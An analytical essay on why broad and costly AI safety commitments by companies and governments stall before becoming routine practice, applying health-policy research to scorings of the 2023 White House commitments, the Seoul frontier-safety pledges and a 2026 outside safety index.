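# Why broad and costly AI safety commitments stall before they become institutional practice

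## What it takes for a commitment to become routine

An AI safety commitment is a public undertaking by a company or government to take some precaution with artificial intelligence, such as testing a model before release or keeping a person in charge of an automated decision. Most are preventive, meaning they are public promises or adopted rules to act before harm occurs. The organisation must spend resources now, and the benefit, if there is one, is an accident that does not happen, so nobody can point to it afterwards.

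Companies and governments have made many AI safety commitments since 2023. That July, AI companies began to sign the 2023 White House commitments, eight voluntary promises on safety, security and trust. Developers of the most capable models have also published frontier safety frameworks, policies in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test a model for and what they will do when they find them. Some of those policies included a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model that reached a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. US federal agencies must apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, the official term for government uses with significant effects on people. The 2026 White House accord, which the US administration and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audit.

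The implementation gap is the difference between what an organisation promised and what it does. To close it, the organisation has to turn the promise into an institutional practice, meaning work that people do routinely because it has an owner, a procedure, resources and a check, and that continues when staff and leaders change. Researchers use the word "institutionalisation" loosely. *Domains and processes for institutionalizing evidence-informed health policy-making*, a literature review, found meanings ranging from "routinized" to "permanent", with long-term viability as the one idea common to all of them. In *The politics of institutionalizing preventative health*, Boswell, Cairney and St Denny (2019) use Meyer and Rowan's stricter wording, in which rules and procedures take on "a rulelike status in social thought and action".

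### From promise to practice

Six things have to follow a commitment before it becomes routine: a specific requirement, a named owner, money and staff, a repeated procedure, a check, and survival through a change of leadership. Parts of this list are familiar from other fields. *Evaluating the Process and Extent of Institutionalization*, a case study of a health-policy unit in Burkina Faso, uses a World Bank framework that requires a formal mandate, regular output and adequate resources. The order is a simplification, since a real organisation may receive money before deciding how to spend it.

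Suppose an AI developer announces, "We will test models for dangerous capabilities." The commitment doesn't specify which models or capabilities to test, how hard the tests should be, or what happens afterwards. An engineer who asks the model three questions about nerve agents the day before a launch would satisfy the wording.

A specific requirement closes that loophole. For example, a company could require staff to run a fixed set of tasks in chemistry, biology and computer intrusion on every new model before releasing it outside the company, record the scores, and hold back any model above a stated score. Two independent readers could then agree on whether the company has met the commitment. But this requirement doesn't assign the work to anyone, so the research and product groups may each assume in good faith that the other is running the tests.

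The company names an owner, say a head of evaluations. Without money and staff, this person can do little more than report that the tests did not take place, and a budget for one launch pays for only one round of testing. According to *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings*, an organisation can keep a practice going on temporary money without having institutionalised it. In the Burkina Faso study, institutionalisation meant that the unit continued after an EU-funded project withdrew its support.

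By the fifth round of a repeated testing procedure, the tests are an ordinary fortnight's work. *Dissemination and implementation of suicide prevention training in one Scottish region* cites an account by Yin in which a new practice passes through improvisation and expansion to "disappearance", when people still do it but no longer think of it as new. The Scottish training had nearly reached that stage. One trainer who taught it on a university nursing course said it was "almost as if it's become part of the programme".

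Routines can also stop working as intended. Staff may keep running evaluation tasks that no longer cover what new models can do, or run them after management has fixed the launch date. A check guards against this if someone who does not report to the head of evaluations compares the records with the requirement and can state in writing that the company fell short.

A commitment with a mandate, staff and funding can still end when the leadership changes. Australia set up a national agency for preventive health in 2011, with a formal mandate, a small staff and some research money. An incoming government cut off its funds in 2013 but lacked the votes to abolish it, so the agency continued to exist without a budget. Boswell, Cairney and St Denny interviewed 25 officials and stakeholders in Australia, New Zealand and England about three such agencies. They attribute the Australian failure to a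 combination of the agency's association with the party that had created it, opposition from the tobacco, alcohol and food industries, a skeleton staff with no protected budget, and a lack of early successes.

New Zealand's agency, founded a year later, lasted longer. It kept to a narrow remit of health promotion, and Boswell and colleagues judge that it hindered leadership on preventive policy more than it helped. A testing team could last in the same way, by running only tests that no launch depends on. By their account, Public Health England did best of the three, pursuing prevention quietly behind technical work that few people disputed. The UK government still closed it in 2021.

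### Breadth and cost

Some commitments are harder to make routine than others. A broad commitment covers many risks, activities or bodies at once. A costly commitment takes money, staff, time or competitive position to keep. A commitment can have either property, both or neither, as four invented examples show. A promise to publish an address for reports of security flaws in one product is narrow and takes few resources to keep. "Safety guides everything we do" is about as broad as a promise can be, and it takes no resources to keep. A promise to hold one finished model back for six months while outside biologists test it is narrow and very costly. A promise to test every model for every serious danger, before and after release, and to withdraw whatever fails, is both broad and costly.

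Breadth causes problems mostly at the early steps, because there are more requirements to write, more owners to appoint and more groups to persuade. Problems from cost arise whenever someone looks for savings or a competitor moves first.

### Clarity, congruity and capacity

Political scientists studied promises of this kind in health and social policy for years before AI companies began making them. UK governments have presented reforms under some version of "prevention is better than cure" since 1950. Cairney and St Denny (2020), in *Why isn't government policy more preventive?*, describe an unusually large gap between those statements and the results. They argue that prevention policy can fail to progress even when a government makes a high-profile and sincere commitment to it. Their book of the same title compares the UK and Scottish governments across health, families, justice and employability.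 According to the Centre on Constitutional Change's summary of the book, no government had found a way to turn prevention into detailed, consistent and defendable policies.

Cairney, St Denny and Boswell (2022), in *Why is health improvement policy so difficult to secure?*, group the causes under three headings. Clarity is agreement on what a commitment requires in practice. Congruity is the fit between a commitment and an organisation's existing routines, budgets and priorities. Administrative capacity is the staff, skills, money, authority and continuity an organisation needs to carry out a decision. The essay draws together their own earlier case studies and a review of other people's, and the one reviewer of its first version approved it with reservations.

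Vagueness helps at the start because hardly anyone opposes preventing problems. A government that leaves "prevention" undefined can build a coalition of people who would disagree about any particular measure. Boswell's earlier work on obesity in Australia and the UK describes three groups that could support the same strategy while meaning different things by prevention. Radical campaigners meant reducing the social inequalities that drive obesity. Public-health specialists usually meant strict rules on how companies make and market food, and a more moderate camp meant medical treatment and advertising for healthier choices.

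Disagreement over prevention policy starts when officials have to choose a specific measure. By then, the dispute is largely out of public view, where the people with the most resources have the advantage. Cairney and colleagues find that such disputes generally end in minimal change. Cairney and St Denny add that policymakers' commitment falls as they work out what prevention involves. Proposing a preventive service is much easier than naming the existing service that has to shrink to pay for it.

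A detailed plan does not necessarily make a commitment routine. "Health in All Policies", a strategy for making every government department consider its effects on health, came with a World Health Organization starter kit and standard advice. Yet almost every relevant study in the review that Cairney and colleagues draw on reported an implementation gap. Even basic terms such as "upstream" and "collaboration" had remained open to interpretation.

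Congruity fails for more ordinary reasons. The benefits of prevention take longer to appear than the few years between elections, so urgent problems take priority. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health departments postponed their work on chronic disease and moved resources to infection control, although people with chronic disease were the most vulnerable to the virus. Reformers can demand a new way of working that conflicts with the practices around it, or they can fit their aim into existing work and give up much of what they wanted. Work outside this group also suggests that fit matters. *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* cites research from 1989 that linked standard routines, and a programme's fit with the host organisation's mission and core operations, to the programme becoming established.

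Prevention also resembles a capital investment whose return nobody has agreed how to measure. The benefits are spread thinly and arrive late, while the burdens fall on identifiable people who object. Sure Start, a British programme of early help for families, had a good reputation and still lost much of its funding after the change of government in 2010. Capacity here includes the ability to overcome opposition. Cairney and colleagues observe that governments tend to prefer persuasion and voluntary schemes to compulsion when a preventive measure would hurt a powerful industry. Most of the evidence they cite suggests that such schemes do not deliver what their sponsors claim. Tobacco is their main example of a government moving on to regulation.

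Even the most determined governments would meet these problems, according to *Prevention*, a short policy brief by Cairney, Boswell and St Denny. Ministers can attend to only a small part of what they are responsible for, and they depend on departments, local bodies and firms that they do not control. The common explanation that leaders lack political will does not easily fit South Australia's Health in All Policies programme. The programme had its own unit and support at the centre of the state government, but it fell well short of its stated aims as prominent champions lost influence and austerity set in. The explanation is also close to circular, because the usual evidence of weak will is the inaction it is meant to explain.

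A leader's will matters, and the South Australian programme suffered setbacks exactly when its champions did. The cases suggest only that a sincere leader is not enough.

### Seven focus groups in England

In 2022 the UK government gave legal status to England's 42 integrated care systems, which are partnerships of the National Health Service (NHS), local councils and voluntary organisations. Their aims included a shift to prevention. For *New political science analysis of the renewed push for preventive health* (2025), Cairney, Boswell and colleagues asked people who worked in these systems whether anything would be different this time. An open call in February 2024 drew 80 responses, and that spring the team held seven online focus groups of about 90 minutes each. The 60 participants came from 22 systems and all seven NHS regions.

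Participants did not agree on what prevention was. Some wanted to make a moral case about inequality, others wanted to make a practical case about freeing hospital beds, and some disliked the word and preferred to drop it. Nearly all said that short-term pressures, such as winter demand and the need to discharge patients, push long-term work aside. Several complained that preventive projects have to prove they will save money, while heart surgery does not. Funding was often non-recurrent, which meant making the business case repeatedly. Many successes were local, depended on key individuals and were hard to scale up. The last group came from a single system that the researchers had picked for its progress, but its members said much the same as everyone else, partly because budget cuts had affected them too.

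This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The participants were volunteers recruited by the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations and also helped to pay for the research and supplied two of the four authors. Participants received a blog post on the three headings in advance and saw a presentation on them at the start of each session, so the fit between their complaints and the headings counts for little. The study recorded what practitioners think gets in the way, but did not measure whether systems with more clarity or capacity did more preventive work.

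An investigation of the same systems by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, supports one of the complaints. According to LocalGov, a trade news site, the auditors found that NHS England had told the systems to take a long-term, preventive approach and had then set them targets for short-term matters such as financial management and treatment backlogs. NHS England had allocated £97 million for prevention across all 42 systems, an average of a little over £2 million each.

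### Where coordination fits

The model has no separate category for coordination, though much of what the participants described was bodies failing to work together. Part of the problem is congruity, because each body answers for its own statutory duties and budget and puts joint work second. Other departments may also see a health strategy as a takeover, a reaction common enough that researchers call it "health imperialism". The rest of the problem is capacity, because joint plans and shared data take staff time and somebody needs the authority to oversee it all.

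Cairney and colleagues report that if prevention becomes "everyone's business", no one may end up responsible for it. Participants wanted both wide involvement and a person or body that answers for the result, which the researchers call a difficult balancing act. Reorganising is unlikely to resolve this, because a study of Danish municipalities, cited in the 2022 essay, found that reorganisations tended to reproduce the problems they were meant to solve.

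The same division can help with the hypothetical testing promise. If the developer relies on a government institute to test its models before release, congruity requires the institute's schedule to match the launch calendar, and capacity requires the institute to have testers with the right skills who are free at that time. Either failure would look like poor coordination from outside, but they would need different remedies.

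### Carrying the model over to AI

The model comes from health and social policy, so applying it to AI is an inference. It is reasonable to expect some of it to carry over, because AI commitments require spending now to guard against uncertain future harm, often begin in language that nobody could oppose, and must compete with an organisation's other work.

However, the differences are large. Cairney and colleagues study governments, which face elections and annual budgets, while many AI commitments come from companies that face competitors and investors. Health departments also know a good deal about the harm that smoking and poor diet do, whereas some of the harms that AI developers promise to prevent have never occurred. And a company can change its release process far faster than a state can change its health service, so a new practice is easier to start but also to drop.

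Another difficulty, which would arise in any field, is that the three headings are broad enough to fit almost any failure after the fact. The model is useful only if it distinguishes commitments that last from those that do not. If clarity matters, narrow promises with a clear test of whether they have been kept should last longer than vague but similarly demanding ones from the same company. If congruity matters, promises that fit the existing release process should outlast promises that delay it. If capacity matters, the same rule should lead to more work in well-staffed bodies than in thinly staffed ones.

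## How much of what AI companies pledged has been carried out

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced the first seven companies to sign its voluntary AI commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised new security testing, a watermarking process for AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

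The three-page document did not define what would count as keeping a promise, and the White House set up no procedure for checking whether companies had kept theirs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to supply both in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored all 16 signatories on what they had published about themselves by 31 December 2024.

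### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

To score the companies, the researchers needed criteria that two independent readers could apply with the same result. They split the eight commitments into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes/no indicator. For example, one commitment included "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. A company earned the point if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

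The evidence came from the companies' own blog posts, technical reports, product policies and similar documents. Wang and colleagues searched by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find pages they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the material that determined its score. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

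| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
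| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The average company scored 53.3%. The paper's abstract gives 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the edition, but the published table of indicator scores adds up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53.3%. Wang and colleagues give the same figure in the text of the conference version.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Most of the others scored between a third and just over half. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

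The two figures for weight security differ because of how one company, Palantir, was scored. Palantir builds software on top of AI models and, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models itself, so they gave it all three points by default. With those points the average is 22.9%, the figure in the text of the conference version. But that text also lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. The abstract's figure of 17% matches that list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48. The lower figure better describes what companies showed they had done.

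Default points also raised the score for marking AI-generated content. Eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce audio or images but still received full marks. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. If all 32 points given to the companies without such models were defaults, removing them and Palantir's three, along with the corresponding questions, would lower the overall average to about 50%.

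An earlier, less systematic check had similar results. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, the companies had taken steps on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting.

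### Did costly promises fare worse?

The researchers did not measure what any promise cost, so testing whether costly promises stall depends on judging which ones were costly. Comparing actions within one commitment helps because the signatories and general subject stay the same.

On information sharing, all 16 companies had joined a forum on safety standards, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal standards agency convened. Nine showed that they shared non-public safety information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Joining a consortium takes some staff time. Opening an unreleased model to government testers also means giving up some control over what others learn about the product, and possibly over when it can launch.

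The public reporting scores drop similarly. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to market forces, since a description of capabilities is also advertising. Fifteen published a list of prohibited uses, and twelve described specific limitations. But only five published evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, and only five the results of adversarial tests used to decide whether a model was fit for release. Those results take specialist work to produce and may embarrass the company.

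This is the most useful comparison in the study because the companies promised to publish, so one that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing still broke its promise. Companies had to report dangerous-capability evaluations only as far as they could responsibly disclose them. That exception could explain a missing detail about a biological test, but hardly the absence of any safety evaluation.

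Red-teaming fits the pattern too. Seven companies showed that their own staff had done it on the required subjects, and eight showed that outsiders had, but only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the White House's list. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

Other results fit less well:

- No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is surely cheaper than securing a data centre. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers decided that it covered only part of what the commitment asked for.
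- Only seven companies showed that they had included AI systems in an existing "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, although this needed no new programme.
- Twelve companies earned the point for safety research, which can be very expensive.

The safety research result may reflect the test more than the companies' spending. OpenAI earned its point for writing its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework, which costs far less than a research programme. The cheaper promises also generally had easier tests. Membership of the consortium earned a company the point for joining a forum, whereas the point for sharing information with government required a sustained channel for non-public information. Part of the drop from 16 companies to two therefore comes from the researchers' stricter requirement.

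Marking AI-generated content is the best counterexample, because it takes substantial engineering work and the companies it applied to mostly did it. Many of them used Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. With a shared standard, each company doesn't have to design its own system, and it can add the standard to its image-generation software without delaying a launch. This is an example of good congruity, as described in the previous section, and it may have mattered more than the amount of work involved.

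The scores therefore give some support to the view that companies are less likely to keep costly promises, particularly those that give an outsider information or influence over a release. But the lower scores could be due to harder tests rather than cost.

### Which companies did more

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The later group had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so lack of time probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. This is plausible because the White House's July version covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, and several of the first seven companies built such models.

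Scores differ even more sharply between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The rubric accounts for a little of this gap. Amazon, for example, earned two information-sharing points because it belonged to the forum, but two points out of 30 add less than seven percentage points, and the gap is nearly 34. Members are also mostly large companies with staff to write technical reports, and the study cannot distinguish companies that do more safety work from those that document it better.

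### What a zero can mean

A score of zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish how they had kept them, so a company could keep a promise in full and still score zero. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no credit, because nothing it published showed that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

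The problem is greatest for weight security, where a company may have good reason to keep quiet because a detailed description of who can reach the weights, and through which systems, would help a thief. Still, companies can evidently disclose something without helping an attacker. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google disclosed that they limited access to weights. The low average supports the claim that most companies gave the public no grounds for confidence in their security, but it does not establish that most of them had poor security.

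Some promises made little sense for the company that signed them. Scale AI tests other developers' models as part of its business, yet it scored zero on internal red-teaming because it had not described testing Donovan, its own product for military and intelligence planning. The commitment to protect model weights covered proprietary and unreleased models, but Stability AI publishes its models' weights, so it has little to guard after a release, although a theft beforehand could still matter. The researchers made allowances for Palantir on weights and for companies without audio or image models on watermarking, but not in every case.

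The study may also have scored companies on models that the commitments did not cover. It used each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. On a strict reading of the July 2023 wording, signatories promised nothing about models weaker than the best then available. The September version lowered the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, but a flagship model might not have met either threshold.

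A larger gap is that nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show how much of the 53% the pledge produced. The automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signature. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. The rubric gives a company that promised to continue an existing practice the same credit as one that started from nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments publish a report within about six months on what they did for each promise, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed. They cite Anthropic's public page, which matches its actions to its commitments, as a partial model.

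### What a point can hide

The rubric can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the first anniversary of the commitments, contains stronger examples. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers' safety work, judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but often implementing them weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bug bounties that excluded important problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). He thought the wording was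 loose enough that such a scheme arguably complied.

The two assessments conflict on OpenAI. Transformer reported in 2024 that the company's bounty excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that the bounty covered such problems. A binary score based on a company's own description can't establish what a scheme covers in practice.

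A yes/no indicator also doesn't measure how well a company did the work. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on its o1 model. But Transformer also cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. One whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. This is one person's account of one release, but such an indicator would miss the kind of failure it describes, in which a company runs safety tests without making the launch depend on them.

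### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The signatories promised to develop frontier safety frameworks, including the thresholds at which they would act. This promise is easier to check than one to "advance privacy" because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

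The most recent evidence, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers seven of the 16 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had published a framework by June 2026. Z.ai had not, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. At least five of the 16 had therefore published a framework. The institute picks companies mainly for the strength of their models, so the proportion among the other nine could be higher or lower.

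This is good follow-through compared with much of the White House record, at least among the largest American developers. But the promise may not be the only cause, since the institute links the latest round of new and revised frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The documents also vary in substance. According to the Future of Life Institute, some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision. A company can publish such a document, and so keep the easily checked part of its promise, without changing how it releases models.

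### How outside reviewers graded the companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action against large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered public documents, test results and press reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

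Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against fixed descriptions of performance, each covering the areas they knew. The institute let them decide how to weigh the indicators. It averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Published framework |
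|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | Not a full one |

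The grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above D+ there. The institute also reported that four of the leading developers had weakened their pause pledges.

These grades reflect the reviewers' own standards for good practice rather than whether companies kept their pledges, so a company could do everything it had pledged and still receive a D. Z.ai received a D- for safety frameworks without having published one. The Future of Life Institute attributes that grade largely to the rules Chinese companies work under. Some indicators have little to do with any pledge in this section, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would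 be safe.

The survey may have affected the ranking more than that single indicator suggests. The top five companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, all answered it. More open companies may have better practices, but reviewers also had less information about companies that did not reply, and poor disclosure can look the same as poor safety. The institute acknowledges this problem and does not try to assess spending on weight security, because companies so rarely disclose it. The newer index therefore provides no second assessment of weight security, the White House commitment with the lowest score.

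The institute's own position is also a reason for some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute says in its methodology that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one or two severe reviewers pulled down an average. The factual entries, such as whether a company has published a framework, depend much less on anyone's outlook than the letter grades do.

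Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for others to download and modify. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add the safety controls their setting requires. It said there is also a risk in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on that risk.

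The objection has some force for particular indicators. One measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company can hardly do after releasing the weights. But the objection does not explain the lack of a full safety framework, since an open-weight developer can still state which dangers it tests for and what result would stop a release. The case for doing so is arguably stronger than for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because an open-weight developer cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

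## Unclear goals

Wang and colleagues had to decide what the 2023 White House commitments meant before they could check whether companies had kept them. They had the most trouble with the seventh, in which companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company could protect children by stopping its model from producing abuse images, or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. These are different jobs for different staff, and the commitment doesn't specify which is preferable.

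Suppose a company has signed a promise to advance privacy. Its lawyers think complying with existing data-protection law is enough. A research engineer thinks the company should strip personal details from its training data, which would occupy a team for months. The product managers think the promise means adding a button that lets users delete their chats. When they meet to discuss next year's budget, the engineer can't show that the promise requires the expensive work, and the lawyers can truthfully say the company already advances privacy. The work doesn't start, even though nobody has refused to do it.

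Much the same happens between organisations. A developer controls the model, the test results and the release date, while a campaign group that reads the promise differently can only point to the wording. Cairney and colleagues found that in health policy, the parties with the most resources had the advantage once a dispute over details moved out of public view. The White House commitments also had no completion date. Signatories said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so a company could do nothing for a year without missing a deadline.

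The vaguest promises did not have the lowest scores. The seventh commitment averaged 55%, slightly above the overall average, and companies earned about two thirds of the points available for privacy and children. Because the researchers gave a point for any constructive step, vague wording made points easier to earn and less informative. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which is fairly specific work, so a clear goal is evidently not enough to get something done.

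### Matland's four cases

The political scientist Richard Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, argued that the effect of vagueness depends on how much the parties disagree. He classified policies by ambiguity and conflict. A policy is ambiguous if its goal is unclear or if people don't know how to reach it. Conflict arises when several organisations think a policy affects their interests and want incompatible things from it. Ambiguity and conflict can each be high or low, which gives four cases, and a different factor has the most influence on the outcome in each. Matland wrote decades before these AI commitments, so the placement of the examples in the last column is a judgement.

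| Matland's case | Ambiguity | Conflict | Main influence on the outcome | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Marking AI-generated images with a shared standard |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Letting government testers examine a model directly |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions | Protecting children |
| Symbolic | High | High | Strength of local coalitions | "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" |

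Marking images is close to the administrative case because companies had a shared technical standard to follow and little reason to oppose it. Six of the eight signatories with audio or image models sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind that standard, so they had helped to write it. Matland would expect a well-resourced company to succeed here. Apple is an exception. It scored zero despite being one of the richest companies in the world, though it was also the last to sign.

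It is easy to tell whether a government institute has direct access to a model, but developers have commercial reasons to refuse it. Matland predicts that in such political cases, the work gets done if someone can compel it or offer enough in exchange. The White House could not compel access, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had given it. Some of the other 14 signatories did not build frontier models, so the institute may have had little to examine at those companies.

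Hardly anyone opposes protecting children, but companies disagree about what it involves. In an experimental case like this, practice varies with the staff and partners each company happens to have. Meta, for example, worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This variation can be useful if someone compares the results and tells everyone what worked, but the White House didn't assign anyone to do that.

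The last example comes from the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III and a group of technology companies launched in December 2026. People who agree that AI companies should be accountable may disagree sharply about whether the companies should answer to customers, courts, a regulator or an international body. Matland calls such cases symbolic and expects their results to vary from place to place, depending on which coalition is strongest there.

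The classification works less well for promises this general because their ambiguity can hide conflict. "Empower trust and safety teams" looks like an experimental case until someone proposes letting the team stop a launch. It then belongs with the symbolic cases, even though its wording and everyone's interests are the same as before.

### Rewriting one promise

A company might reasonably understand "empowering" its trust and safety team, which deals with problems such as fraud and harassment, in any of these ways:

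- hiring more people and giving them a larger budget
- giving them better tools for finding and banning abusive users
- letting them stop a product launch
- bringing them together under one executive who reports to the chief executive
- moving them into the product groups, where they can influence designs early

The last two readings are incompatible, since one gathers the team together and the other disperses it. The others can also conflict in practice. A company could double the team's staff while taking away its say over launches, or give it a veto while cutting its budget. Either choice would strengthen the team under one reading and weaken it under another.

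Wang and colleagues' test did not fully settle this, because they scored whether a company "adequately resources the team and/or provides it the authority" to address risks. The "and/or" means a company can pass by providing either resources or authority, and the scorer must decide how much funding is "adequate". Google and Inflection passed because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

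A decidable criterion, meaning a test on which two independent readers would agree, needs an actor, an action, a date and evidence. One possible version for a company that signed in July 2023 is:

> By 31 January 2024, the chief executive will give the head of trust and safety written authority to block the release of any generative AI model to users outside the company until the head has signed a risk review. Only the chief executive may overrule the head, and must do so in writing. By 31 July 2024, and every six months after that, the company will publish this written authority, how many models the head reviewed and blocked, and how many times the chief executive overruled the head.

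Suppose the head refuses to sign a review and the product group launches the model the next day. Under the original wording, the company could point to its large trust and safety budget and say it had kept its promise. Under the new wording, the launch breaks the promise unless the chief executive overruled the head in writing, in which case the next report must include that decision.

The meaning of "a release to outside users" is still somewhat ambiguous. A trial with 50 paying customers presumably qualifies, but a contractor testing the model at home is a harder case. The published numbers also need careful interpretation, because a head who stopped nothing in six months may have reviewed only safe models or may have been afraid to object. A company could meet the criterion by appointing someone who approves everything.

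The rewritten promise also reflects only one reading of the original. A company that spent heavily on moderators but gave them no power over launches would now fail, and its managers could fairly object that they had never agreed to a veto. Companies would probably have been less willing to sign this version in 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that they apply only to companies for which they make sense. Limiting who signs would help make the goals specific, because a few similar companies can agree on detailed wording more easily than 16 different ones can.

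### What the scorers' agreement measures

The two scorers in the White House study initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, an agreement rate of 75.6%. This is a rough measure of how ambiguous the commitments were.

That figure overstates how much the wording guided them, because two people giving yes/no answers will often agree by luck. If each scorer had handed out points at random at the final average rate of 53.3%, they would have agreed on about half the pairs (0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.502). Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it comes to:

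(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

Wang and colleagues describe their raw rate of agreement as substantial, but a kappa of 0.51 is only moderate by the labels researchers commonly use. The 0.51 is an estimate that assumes both scorers awarded points at close to the final rate.

The average agreement of 75.6% also includes indicators that were very easy to score. All 16 companies belonged to the same consortium, so scorers had little reason to disagree about whether a company had joined a forum. If they agreed on nearly all of the easy indicators, they must have agreed on less than 75.6% of the rest.

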